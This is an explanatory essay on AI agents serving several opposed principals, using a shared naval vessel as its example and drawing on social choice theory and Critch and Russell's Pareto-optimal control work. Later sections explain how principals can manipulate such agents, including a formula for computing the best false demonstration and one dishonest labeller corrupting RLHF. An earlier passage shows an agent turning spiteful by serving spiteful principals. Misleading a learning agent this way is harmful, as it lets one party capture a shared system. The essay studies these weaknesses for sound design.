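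These results depend on how the blocs value partial service. Suppose the vessel can divide its hours freely and each bloc's utility is the square root of its share. Each bloc would rather have half the hours for certain than toss a coin for all of them. An even split gives each bloc a utility of about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while giving either bloc all the hours yields a total of 1. A weight of 0.6 on A now gives it about 69% of the hours. Because the blocs are no longer strictly opposed, changing the weight shifts the split gradually.

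### A good compromise tolerates rough weights

With the original three missions, A's escort scores *w*, B's escort scores 1 − *w*, and the joint patrol scores *c* whatever the weights. The joint patrol scores highest when *c* is larger than both *w* and 1 − *w*.

| Value of *c* | Weights on A for which the joint patrol wins |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 0.6 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 | None (it ties at 0.5) |
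| 0.4 | None |

At *c* = 0.6, the blocs can disagree about exact weights as long as they agree that neither should have more than 0.6. Critch and Russell's main example allows a slightly wider range. Two people share a cake, and each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. If the weights are fixed, halving the cake gives the highest weighted sum when each person's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

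Harsanyi argued for giving people equal weight, so larger blocs would get more weight. He thought a moral judgement should be one you would make if you had an equal chance of being anyone affected, in which case you would choose whatever gave the highest average utility. If 65% of the people belong to A, an impartial observer would have a 65% chance of belonging to A, and at *c* = 0.6 would choose A's escort, which is worth 0.65 on average, over the joint patrol. States that own a vessel as equal partners would probably want equal weights for the blocs instead, which would give them the joint patrol.

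### Utilities have no common unit

Even equal weights mean little unless the blocs' utilities share a unit. Suppose B doubles every number it reports without changing its preferences. An agent that adds the numbers with equal weights then scores B's escort at 2, the joint patrol at 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, and A's escort at 1, so it escorts B. Doubling B's numbers has the same effect as giving A a weight of one-third, which is outside the range in which the joint patrol wins. Any multiplier above 1.5 would also lead the agent to escort B.

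People have long disagreed about whether there is a correct unit for comparing different people's utilities. In 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another without anyone being able to discover it (Russell 2019, *Human Compatible*). Harsanyi answered that people compare utilities all the time, for instance when a family on a trip has one nut left and gives it to whoever needs it most. They imagine having the other person's position, tastes and background, and assume that both of them would then have similar basic reactions. Harsanyi conceded that nobody can test this assumption directly, but pointed out that we also rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all.

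Russell suspects that people's scales differ, but typically not by very large factors. A machine could start with broad guesses about these scales and refine them through observation.

These replies are more convincing for people than for states. It is hard to imagine being a ministry, and a ministry has no reactions of its own to compare with anyone else's. An agent could instead compare the people who depend on each convoy, but an error of a factor of 1.5 is enough to change the mission.

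Harsanyi held that anyone whose choices meet his conditions acts as if they had compared people's utilities, whether or not the comparison means anything, so refusing to compare doesn't avoid the problem. In practice, a designer has to pick a unit, and each unit tends to favour someone.

| How the designer sets the unit | Who tends to benefit |
|---|---|
| Use the numbers as reported | The bloc that reports larger numbers |
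| Set each bloc's worst available mission to 0 and its best to 1 | The bloc with less at stake in the voyage |
| Set each bloc's destruction to 0 and its best possible future to 1 | The bloc whose future depends more on the voyage |
| Ask how much money each bloc would pay | The richer bloc |
| Count the smallest improvements that people can notice | The bloc with more sensitive people |

Russell mentions fixing the extremes for individuals, with immediate death at 0 and a maximally happy life at 1. He also suggests comparing outcomes with extra waiting time at an airport, since everyone has roughly the same amount of time. Waiting time wouldn't be a neutral measure between navies, because a large navy has many more crew hours to spare than a small one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss counting noticeable improvements, and also a method based on how many people's gains would balance a given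 benefit to others. The second method already assumes that we should add people's well-being together, so it can't justify doing so.

Scaling by the available missions also lets an option that the agent would never choose change its decision. Suppose someone adds a naval drill that would close B's main port, worth −1 to B and 0 to A. B's utilities now run from −1 to 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they are 1 for B's escort, 0.8 for the joint patrol and 0.5 for A's escort. A's utilities don't change. The totals are now 1.5 for A's escort, 1.4 for the joint patrol and 1 for B's escort, so A gets the vessel. Fixed extremes avoid this problem, but the blocs would first have to agree on what counts as the destruction of a state or its best possible future.

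### When each bloc wants the other to lose

So far, each bloc has cared only about its own convoy. Let *a* and *b* be the benefits that A and B get from the vessel, measured in a common unit, and suppose that each bloc's utility is its own benefit minus λ times the other's. With equal weights, the sum is

(a − λb) + (b − λa) = (1 − λ)(a + b)

If λ is below 1, the agent makes the same choice as it would without the hostility. If λ is exactly 1, the sum is always zero and the blocs are strictly opposed, even if the joint patrol gives each of them 90% of the benefit of its own escort. If λ is above 1, the agent maximises the sum by making the total benefit as low as possible.

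For example, let λ be 1.5 and suppose the vessel could sabotage both blocs' ports, causing each bloc a loss of 1. Each bloc values this at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. At *c* = 0.6, it values the joint patrol at 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Both blocs prefer the sabotage, so Pareto optimality rules out the joint patrol. The agent would act spitefully just by serving spiteful principals faithfully. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* argues that making AI systems less spiteful could make them less likely to risk conflicts that harm everyone.

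Milder hostility also matters when the weights are unequal. If λ is 0.5 for both blocs, the joint patrol at *c* = 0.6 wins only when A's weight is between about 0.47 and 0.53, instead of between 0.4 and 0.6.

When only one principal is hostile, maximising the sum favours that principal. If λ is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, the equal-weight sum is a + 0.5b. A's escort then scores 1 and the joint patrol 0.9, so A gets the vessel because it resents B. Kindness puts a principal at a disadvantage. If A is indifferent to B, but B adds 0.6 times A's benefit to its own, A's escort scores 1.6 and the joint patrol 1.56, so A again gets the vessel. Russell describes the same pattern with a robot that maximises the sum of the utilities of a selfish Alice and a caring Bob. Bob typically ends up with less well-being of his own, although he may be happier overall because he cares about Alice's.

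### Leaving out malice

Harsanyi's solution was to leave preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice out of the sum. He argued that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. In his view, someone with hostile preferences still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality has no claim to be considered.

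For the vessel, this means setting λ to 0 and maximising a + b. The agent then runs the joint patrol at *c* = 0.6, however much the blocs hate each other. If hostility was the only source of strict opposition, excluding it makes compromise possible again.

But the agent now overrides what both blocs want, so it no longer meets Harsanyi's Pareto condition if their full preferences count. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, describes a related conflict that the economist Amartya Sen identified. A prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let a second man read it. The second man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the second man reads the book, although both would prefer the prude to read it. Ignoring people's wishes about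 each other's affairs can therefore lead to an outcome that everyone likes less.

Russell broadly sides with Harsanyi. In his 2019 talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, he proposed to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. He is more cautious in *Human Compatible*, where he accepts that designers may reasonably discount malice but warns that envy and pride are much more common and harder to remove. He repeats a story about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood, yet said he was happy because his neighbour had lost more.

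It is also hard to separate envy from care. In Russell's model, suppose that Alice adds 0.5 times Bob's well-being to her own, but also subtracts 0.3 times the amount by which his exceeds hers. Her utility is

a + 0.5b − 0.3(b − a) = 1.3a + 0.2b

This describes the same preferences as a + 0.15b, the utility of someone who cares about Bob slightly and doesn't envy him at all. An agent that sees only Alice's choices can't tell whether removing her envy should raise her concern for Bob from 0.15 to 0.5 or leave it at 0.15.

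In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Ng would ignore concern for others, whether kind or hostile. He argues that including it counts the same welfare more than once, because if B cares about A, A's gains enter the sum through both blocs. Under this rule, the agent doesn't have to decide which attitudes are wicked, and B doesn't lose the vessel because it cares about A. But the rule also discards wishes that many people would want an agent to respect. *Aggregation* gives the examples of wanting other people to be treated fairly and not wanting them to see instructions for building a bomb.

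The main objection to excluding malice is that the agent has to judge its principals. Harsanyi himself held that a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for them, and he conceded that he had no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Russell thinks the alternative is worse, because a robot loyal to a sadistic owner would look for legal or undetectable ways to hurt people. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson faults Russell for insisting that we can't allow AI systems that work only to please their owners.

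The judgement is especially difficult between states. A may want B's fleet weakened out of spite, or because it fears an attack. Harsanyi's exclusion wouldn't apply to fear, which is a concern for A's own welfare, but A could make the same request from either motive. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments that test for spite by seeing whether people will pay to make others worse off, but a frightened state would also pay, so this test wouldn't distinguish the two motives.

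If the agent dismissed A's request as spite but treated a similar one from B as self-defence, A could fairly say that B had captured the agent. The blocs could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a list of forbidden missions, such as any attack on a partner's ports. The agent could then apply the list without working out why a bloc wanted the attack.

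## Opposed principals who also hold different beliefs

Fixed weights suit principals who agree about what each policy will lead to. Two states that share a vessel may well disagree about this. A's analysts might expect raiders in the northern strait while B's expect them in the south. Critch (2017) worked out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* how a Pareto optimal agent must act for principals who disagree about both facts and goals. As evidence comes in, the agent has to give more weight to the goals of whichever principal predicted that evidence better.

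### A bet on the colour of a cake

In the model, which Critch and Russell developed further, each principal has their own utility function and their own beliefs about which states the environment can be in, how the agent's actions change them, and what the agent is likely to observe in each. The principals must agree only on the actions open to the agent, the observations it can receive and the number of steps. The agent remembers everything it has seen and done.

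The principals choose the agent's policy in advance, and they all know the policy and one another's beliefs. This is a demanding assumption, because people who learn that someone disagrees with them usually adjust their own view a little. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already made these adjustments and have no wish to make more.

Their example is the shared cake from the previous section, with a robot to divide it. Alice and Bob each value no cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects

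0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

and Bob expects 27 by the same sum with the colours swapped. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because the colour doesn't affect its scores. It always halves the cake if Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and always gives Bob everything if her weight is lower. At exactly one-third, these two options tie, and the robot could let the colour break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half. Likewise, Bob never gets more than half if Alice's weight is two-thirds or higher. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them with an expected utility of 20 or less.

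Bets of this kind appeal even to strictly opposed blocs. Suppose that fog doesn't affect the value of any mission, but A is 90% sure that the next sailing day will be foggy and B is 90% sure that it will be clear. If the vessel escorts A's convoy in fog and B's in clear weather, each bloc expects 0.9 from the voyage. At *c* = 0.5, a joint patrol or a coin toss would give each only 0.5. Both blocs expect to gain from the bet only because they disagree about the weather.

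### The Pareto-optimal control theorem

Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights, w_A and w_B, such that the agent always picks the action with the highest value of

w_A × P_A(seen | done) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(seen | done) × E_B[U_B]

The terms for A mean the following, and those for B work in the same way:

- E_A[U_A] is the utility that A would expect from the action, given what the agent has seen and done so far and how it will act later. The agent works this out from A's picture of the world, even if B thinks that picture is absurd.
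- P_A(seen | done) is the probability that A's picture gave to the agent's observations so far, taking the agent's actions as given. It measures how well A predicted what the agent would see, with no credit for predicting what the agent would do.
- w_A is A's starting weight, which the theorem leaves open.

If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. Alice therefore wins the bet.

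The proof works by turning two principals into one. The polygon argument from the previous section still holds when each principal judges policies by their own beliefs. The policies that are Pareto optimal before the agent acts are therefore those that maximise w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B]. Suppose a weighted coin is tossed before the agent begins, and the result is hidden. With probability w_A, the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts; otherwise, the same is true of B.

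A policy's average payoff in this imaginary problem is the same weighted sum. A Pareto optimal policy is therefore the best policy for a single decision-maker who doesn't know how the coin landed. This decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update after each observation, so the probability that the coin chose A becomes proportional to w_A × P_A(seen | done), which is the factor in the theorem. If the principals share beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

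The coin links a question of fact (how the world works) to a question of value (whose goals the agent should pursue). Philosophers often regard this as a mistake. Critch suggests that a person who unknowingly balanced several outlooks in this way might feel that they were answering moral questions by observing the world.

### How quickly the priorities shift

The ratio of A's weight to B's changes with each observation:

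new odds = old odds × P_A(observation) / P_B(observation)

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, one red cake shifts the ratio of their weights to 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Three such independent observations shift it to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. The vessel's priorities shift just as fast if the blocs disagree about fog on every sailing day.

| Foggy days in a row | Odds, A to B | A's weight | Mission at *c* = 0.6 | Mission at *c* = 0.9 |
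|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | Joint patrol | Joint patrol |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | A's escort | Tie |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | A's escort | A's escort |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.9986 | A's escort | A's escort |

A good compromise still works when the weights are only roughly right, but not when they shift this much. Even at *c* = 0.9, two foggy days are enough to end the joint patrol.

The odds shift more slowly when the blocs disagree less. If A puts the chance of fog at 55% and B puts it at 45%, each foggy day multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and at *c* = 0.6 the vessel switches to A's escort on the third. The odds also shift more slowly if the blocs learn from the weather. Suppose each bloc treats its forecast as a summary of ten earlier days, nine of one kind and one of the other. Over three foggy days, A's forecast of fog goes from 9/10 to 10/11 to 11/12, and B's goes from 1/10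 to 2/11 to 3/12. The odds then reach 165 to 1, instead of the 729 to 1 they would reach if the forecasts stayed fixed.

The agent compares the blocs' predictions with each other, so a bloc can win without being right. If fog occurs on half of all days, both blocs are equally wrong. But after 100 days, one kind of weather could easily be ahead by ten days, which would put the odds at about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of the luckier bloc.

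Economists had already found a similar pattern in markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine whose share of consumption dwindles to nothing in the long run.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. It moves north, south, east or west across a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that 20% of moves fail because the agent slips into a neighbouring square.

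In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and headed for goal 1. Principal 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so eight successes multiplied Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's by about six. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell permanently to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Being certain is therefore risky under this rule, because a principal can lose all influence over the agent after a single surprise.

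The experiment illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence that the approach would work in practice. In the NIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer noted that the agent could see its position exactly, although the theory covers agents with partial information. Another objected that the agent wasn't doing reinforcement learning, because it planned from models it already had. Two asked how anyone would obtain the principals' beliefs precisely enough.

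A principal can sometimes gain by misreporting its beliefs, although one of the NIPS reviewers also thought that the rule would prevent cheating, because each principal benefits from supplying a model that predicts well. In the cake example, suppose that the starting weights are equal, Bob is honest, and Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake will be red. If it is red, the weights become 5 to 1 in her favour and she still gets all of it. If it is green, they become only 9 to 5 in Bob's favour, so the robot halves it. Alice's expected utility rises from 27 to 29, while Bob's falls to 18, less than he would get if they had agreed to share. Critch lists incentives to be honest among the problems the theory has yet to solve.

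### When the loser can walk away

After three foggy days, the vessel escorts A's convoy on every voyage, and changing B's preferences slightly would no longer change its missions. This isn't capture by A if both blocs understood the rule and agreed to it, though a tester might mistake it for capture. The tester can check by rerunning the agent with three clear days, which would give the vessel to B unless A had captured it.

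B's consent means less if A knew something that B didn't. If A had already seen the fog on a satellite image, the bet would be closer to a swindle. Critch suggests that in such cases one principal might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. A bloc might also tamper with what the agent observes. Fog is hard to fake, but if A had predicted an attack on a convoy and B had predicted calm, A could win control of the vessel by staging an attack.

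The losing bloc may also break the deal. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract once its bets are settled, and they leave to future work the case of principals who keep some active control over the agent.

Suppose *c* is 0.6 and one day's weather decides who controls the vessel for a whole season. Either bloc can leave at any time and get 0.3 per voyage from its own ships, but the vessel can't sail without both. The loser would get 0 by staying, so it leaves, and both blocs get 0.3. The bet seemed to be worth 0.9 to each bloc but is worth only 0.3, half as much as the joint patrol.

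Both blocs would keep to a smaller bet. Suppose the winner gets its own escort on half the voyages and the vessel runs a joint patrol on the rest. The winner then gets 0.8 per voyage and the loser gets 0.3, so the loser gains nothing by leaving. Before the weather is known, each bloc expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, which is still more than the 0.6 it would get from a joint patrol on every voyage.

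Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, analysed an economy with this kind of limit, which allows only arrangements that nobody would ever gain by leaving permanently. Under this limit, a person with wrong beliefs keeps a share of the wealth indefinitely. Without it, only people with correct beliefs would hold wealth in the long run. For a shared agent, the equivalent would be a guarantee that each bloc always gets at least as much as it could get alone, however badly it predicts. As of 2026, nobody appears to have extended the control theorem in this way.

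A losing principal who is slow to revise its beliefs may stay longer than an outsider would expect. Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected at each point by running 100 simulations based on that principal's own beliefs. In the first run, Principal 2 thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the agent changed course, and the estimate fell sharply only then. If B still gives clear weather a 90% chance after three foggy days, it expects to draw level in about four days. B is more likely to withdraw once it accepts that it was wrong about the weather, because it then stops expecting to win the vessel back.

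### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The chance of fog can't be both 90% and 10%, so at least one bloc is wrong about what the bet is worth. The cake bet always produces 30 units of utility in total, while halving the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each expects to win.

Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do but for contradictory reasons. One of Mongin's examples is a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to end the old way of life, and the other because it expects a little extra convenience and no threat to the old ways. Mongin argued that their agreement gives an outside body no reason to fund the bridge, because the body would have to decide which group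 was right, and the agreement doesn't show which one is.

Opponents can agree to a conflict because each expects to win. In an example from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), two men agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so fighting makes sense only to someone who is more than 83% sure of winning. Both men are at least 85% sure. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. The same can happen when people choose a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all favour a two-thirds rule because each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

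This objection weakens the case for priority shifting but doesn't make it illegitimate. Mongin separates the claim that a unanimous preference shows what is best from the democratic principle that people may decide matters for themselves, and thinks the democratic principle survives. If two states sign a treaty that includes a bet, their signatures can make the bet binding. But Pareto optimality gives a designer no further reason to think the bet is a good idea. The practical argument for allowing bets is that they make a shared agent more attractive. Critch and Russell hope this will lead states to share a system instead of racing to build their own.

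Banning every policy that depends on observations would go too far. Both blocs could favour sending the vessel to whichever convoy raiders threaten, even if they agreed about where the raiders were. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a test that separates such plans from pure bets. A change passes only if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. The cake bet fails because Alice prefers it to halving the cake only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if that chance is below one-third.

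The fog bet also fails at *c* = 0.6. At *c* = 0.4 it passes, because both blocs would prefer it to the joint patrol if they agreed that there was a 50% chance of fog. The weather then serves as a coin toss between the two escorts. The test is easier to apply than the control theorem because it requires the blocs' utilities but not their actual beliefs.

Another option is to give the agent a single set of beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues proved in 2004 that if the agent has to follow unanimous preferences only where the principals agree on the relevant probabilities, it must use one weighted sum of their beliefs and another of their utilities. With equal weights, the robot would put the chance of red at 50% and halve the cake. Its priorities would never shift. However, Alice and Bob would both expect to do better with the robot that bets, so they might not choose this one.

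Mongin describes a theorem about conventional agents, which have one set of beliefs and one utility function. If the principals differ in both beliefs and goals, then under some technical conditions such an agent can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one principal's beliefs or one principal's utilities outright. Critch and Russell's agent escapes this result only because its imaginary coin makes its goals depend on which beliefs are correct. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that the difficulty largely remains even when the agent can handle beliefs more flexibly.

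Scholars also disagree about how far the objection reaches. Mongin applied it even when there is no uncertainty, as when two groups know exactly what a bridge will do, but each welcomes a different effect and puts up with the other. By that standard, a joint patrol would be suspect if each bloc valued its own protection and resented the other's. Gilboa and colleagues, in the 2013 paper, accept agreements based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong in the way beliefs can. Their position suits a shared agent better, since opposed blocs could hardly ever compromise if they had to agree for the same reasons.

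Even shared beliefs don't guarantee that an agreement is sound. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that two politicians who consider the same set of probabilities can still reach a spurious agreement. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses a different problem, complementary ignorance, in which people agree on a probability only because each has different private information.

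Mongin gives an example of private information misleading people who agree. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks whether the number of white balls drawn is probably odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball assumes the other person drew a black one, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the total is two and they are both wrong. The observer can work this out from their answers, and so could they if they heard each other. An agent that collects forecasts from two blocs separately is in the observer's position, so it should share each bloc's forecast with the other before the blocs choose its policy.

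## Principals who mislead the agent

An agent can combine only the goals its principals reveal, and a bloc can often do better by misrepresenting its goals. Suppose the blocs disagree about how far north the shared vessel should patrol, on a scale from −1 (far south) to 1 (far north). A's ideal is 0.5, B's is 0, and each bloc prefers positions closer to its ideal. Each bloc demonstrates a position, and the agent patrols at the average.

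Honest demonstrations put the vessel at 0.25. But B can demonstrate −0.5, which moves the average to 0. A can respond by demonstrating the northern end of the scale, and B by demonstrating the southern end.

| A demonstrates | B demonstrates | Vessel's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

The contest ends there, because A would have to demonstrate 2 to bring the vessel back to 0.5. B still gets its ideal, but neither of the two demonstrations the agent learned from reflects anyone's goals.

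B wins because its ideal is in the middle of the scale. If the chart ran from −1 to 2, A could demonstrate 2, B could only respond with −1, and the vessel would patrol at A's ideal. The result depends on where the chart ends, which should be irrelevant.

Economists have studied the same contest among voters. Renault and Trannoy found in *Protecting Minorities through Voting Rules* that voters typically take extreme positions when the outcome is the average of their votes. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2005), they showed that the contest has only one outcome, given by a median formula. For two equal blocs, that outcome is the median of A's ideal, B's ideal and the midpoint of the scale.

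Blocs with ideals at −1 and 1 would have no room to exaggerate because they are already at the ends of the scale. On a scale like this one, lying is therefore a problem for blocs in partial conflict, which also have the most to gain from a compromise.

### Hiding a willingness to compromise

A bloc can also mislead an agent that maximises a weighted sum. At *c* = 0.6, the joint patrol wins for any weight on A between 0.4 and 0.6, but only if both blocs truthfully report how much they value it. Suppose A's weight is 0.51, and A claims that the joint patrol is worth nothing to it. The joint patrol's score falls from 0.6 to about 0.29 (0.49 × 0.6), and A's escort wins with 0.51. B can't prevent this by exaggerating how much it values the joint patrol, because even a reported value of 1 would give the joint patrol a score of only 0.49.

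B gains nothing from the same lie, because the agent escorts A if B calls the joint patrol worthless. A's two-point advantage in weight is harmless when the blocs are honest, but it is enough for A to capture the agent by lying.

Standard training on pooled comparisons follows the Borda rule, under which a bloc's best lie depends on what the other bloc does. Suppose A has 51% of the principals and each bloc votes as a unit. B can lie by ranking the joint patrol first, ahead of its own escort, and A can lie by ranking the joint patrol last.

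| | B is honest | B puts the joint patrol first |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | A's escort | Joint patrol |
| **A puts the joint patrol last** | B's escort | A's escort |

Whatever ballots the two blocs cast, one of them would have done better by changing its own. The vessel's mission then depends on which bloc guesses the other's ballot correctly, which is close to incoherent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who give feedback will act strategically once they understand how a developer combines it, and suggests rules harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging.

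### Computing the best false demonstration

A learner that pools demonstrations matches their average features, so a liar can work backwards from the average it wants. With N demonstrators, the ideal false demonstration has features equal to

N × (the features the liar wants) − (the sum of everyone else's features)

For B in the first example, this is 2 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, the lie in the second row of the table. If no demonstration with those features is possible, the liar looks for the closest one that is.

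In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues showed how to efficiently find the demonstration whose features are closest to the ideal false ones. The unknowns are how often the demonstrator is in each place and takes each action at each step. The constraints ensure that these numbers describe a possible journey, and the aim is to minimise the squared distance from the ideal false features. This is a standard problem that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Some researchers had hoped that manipulation would be too hard to compute, as it is under certain voting rules. Here the liar's main difficulty is knowing what the others will demonstrate.

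Fickinger and colleagues' first paper describes a test on a five-by-six grid, with journeys of 40 steps. The squares had three features, which the second human valued at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first human cared only about the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first human cared only about the third feature, which the second didn't value at all, the second did better with a misleading journey. This fits the theory that people whose goals overlap have less reason to lie, but they tested only these two pairs of preferences.

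### What Gibbard proved

A better learning algorithm can't remove the problem in general. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers any procedure that turns people's actions into an outcome without using chance. It shows that if people may have any preferences at all, such a procedure can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it lets one person choose the outcome or allows at most two outcomes.

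Using chance to choose an outcome gives only limited protection against principals who mislead the agent. Gibbard (1978) proved in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* that a procedure that uses chance and always gives everyone a best strategy must be a random mixture of unilateral procedures, in which only one person can influence the outcome, and duple procedures, in which the outcome is always one of two fixed options.

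Fickinger and colleagues apply both theorems to learning from demonstrations. They treat the humans' possible demonstrations as strategies and the robot's resulting behaviour as the outcome. The theorems then apply to any method the robot uses, such as inverse reinforcement learning or a vote, provided that the humans care only about what the robot does afterwards.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives simple examples of lotteries that nobody can manipulate, and calls them unattractive. One draws a ballot at random and follows it. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. If A has 51 of the vessel's 100 voting officers and *c* is 0.6, the two lotteries give the following results.

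| | A's escort | Joint patrol | B's escort | Expected utility for A | Expected utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 51% | 0% | 49% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Vote on a random pair | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.20 |

The random ballot is fair, but both blocs would rather have the joint patrol, which is worth 0.6 to each. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, the only strategyproof ballot that never leaves everyone preferring some other lottery is a dictatorship. A designer who wants a general rule that nobody can cheat must either accept that it will sometimes miss a good compromise or give the vessel to one bloc.

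These theorems require that people could have any preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features, and that the agent faces many separate choices between two options. Voting on each choice separately, by majority or random ballot, is then strategyproof, because people who vote against their own preference on one choice can only make the outcome of that choice worse for themselves.

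Ordinary RLHF comes close to such a vote under special conditions. The people giving feedback must always pick the option they prefer, and the deployed model must face the same mix of questions they did and give each answer about as often as they picked it. If developers instead tune the model to give only the highest-scoring answer, they return to the Borda rule, which gives people an incentive to lie about their preferences.

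### One dishonest labeller

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one labeller, a person who compares the options, can ruin the result for everyone by lying about their preferences. They examined a method that learns a separate reward for each labeller and maximises a cautious estimate of the average.

Their example has roughly this form, with ten labellers and two options. The first option provides almost one unit of convoy protection. The second provides no protection, 0.01 units of weather data, and an amount of something irrelevant, such as fresh paint, that is slightly larger than the first option's amount of protection. Nine labellers care only about protection, and their values for it add up to 1. The tenth cares only about weather data but claims to care only about paint, as strongly as the method allows.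 This makes the second option look marginally better, and choosing it reduces total welfare from nearly 1 to 0.01.

An agent that maximises the lowest utility also gives people a reason to lie about what they dislike. In another of their examples, one labeller values two options at 0.5 and 0.75, and another values them at 0.5 and 0.375. If both labellers are honest, the agent picks the first option. If the first labeller pretends that the first option is worthless to them, the agent picks the second, and that labeller gains 0.25.

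Kleine Buening and colleagues then used Gibbard's results to work out how much welfare a method must give up to prevent such lies. Suppose each of k labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to anyone else, but they all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. Choosing the second choice gives a total welfare of nearly k. Following one labeller's ballot at random always selects somebody's favourite, for a total of about 1. A vote between two random options rarely includes the second choice if there are many options. In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, or a tenth with ten labellers.

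Two blocs that each vote as a unit count as two labellers, so the limit is a half. The vessel at *c* = 0.9 comes close to this limit, since a random ballot gives the blocs a total of 1, compared with 1.8 from the joint patrol. If the blocs are equal and no outcome is worth less than zero to either, a random ballot always achieves at least half the best total, because each bloc gets its favourite outcome half the time.

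Without that floor at zero, the loss has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who allow outcomes to be worse than a random choice, proved that a random ballot can waste almost all of the achievable welfare. This happens when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. They didn't find that pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems, so the losses there were limited. The pattern seems more likely between states, for instance if B needs an escort to avoid famine and A merely finds one convenient.

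### Taking the median

A designer can prevent lies without a lottery when the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one ideal position and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) states Hervé Moulin's theorem for this case. A rule that treats voters alike is strategyproof exactly when it picks the median of the voters' ideal positions and some fixed positions, called phantom voters, which the designer chooses in advance.

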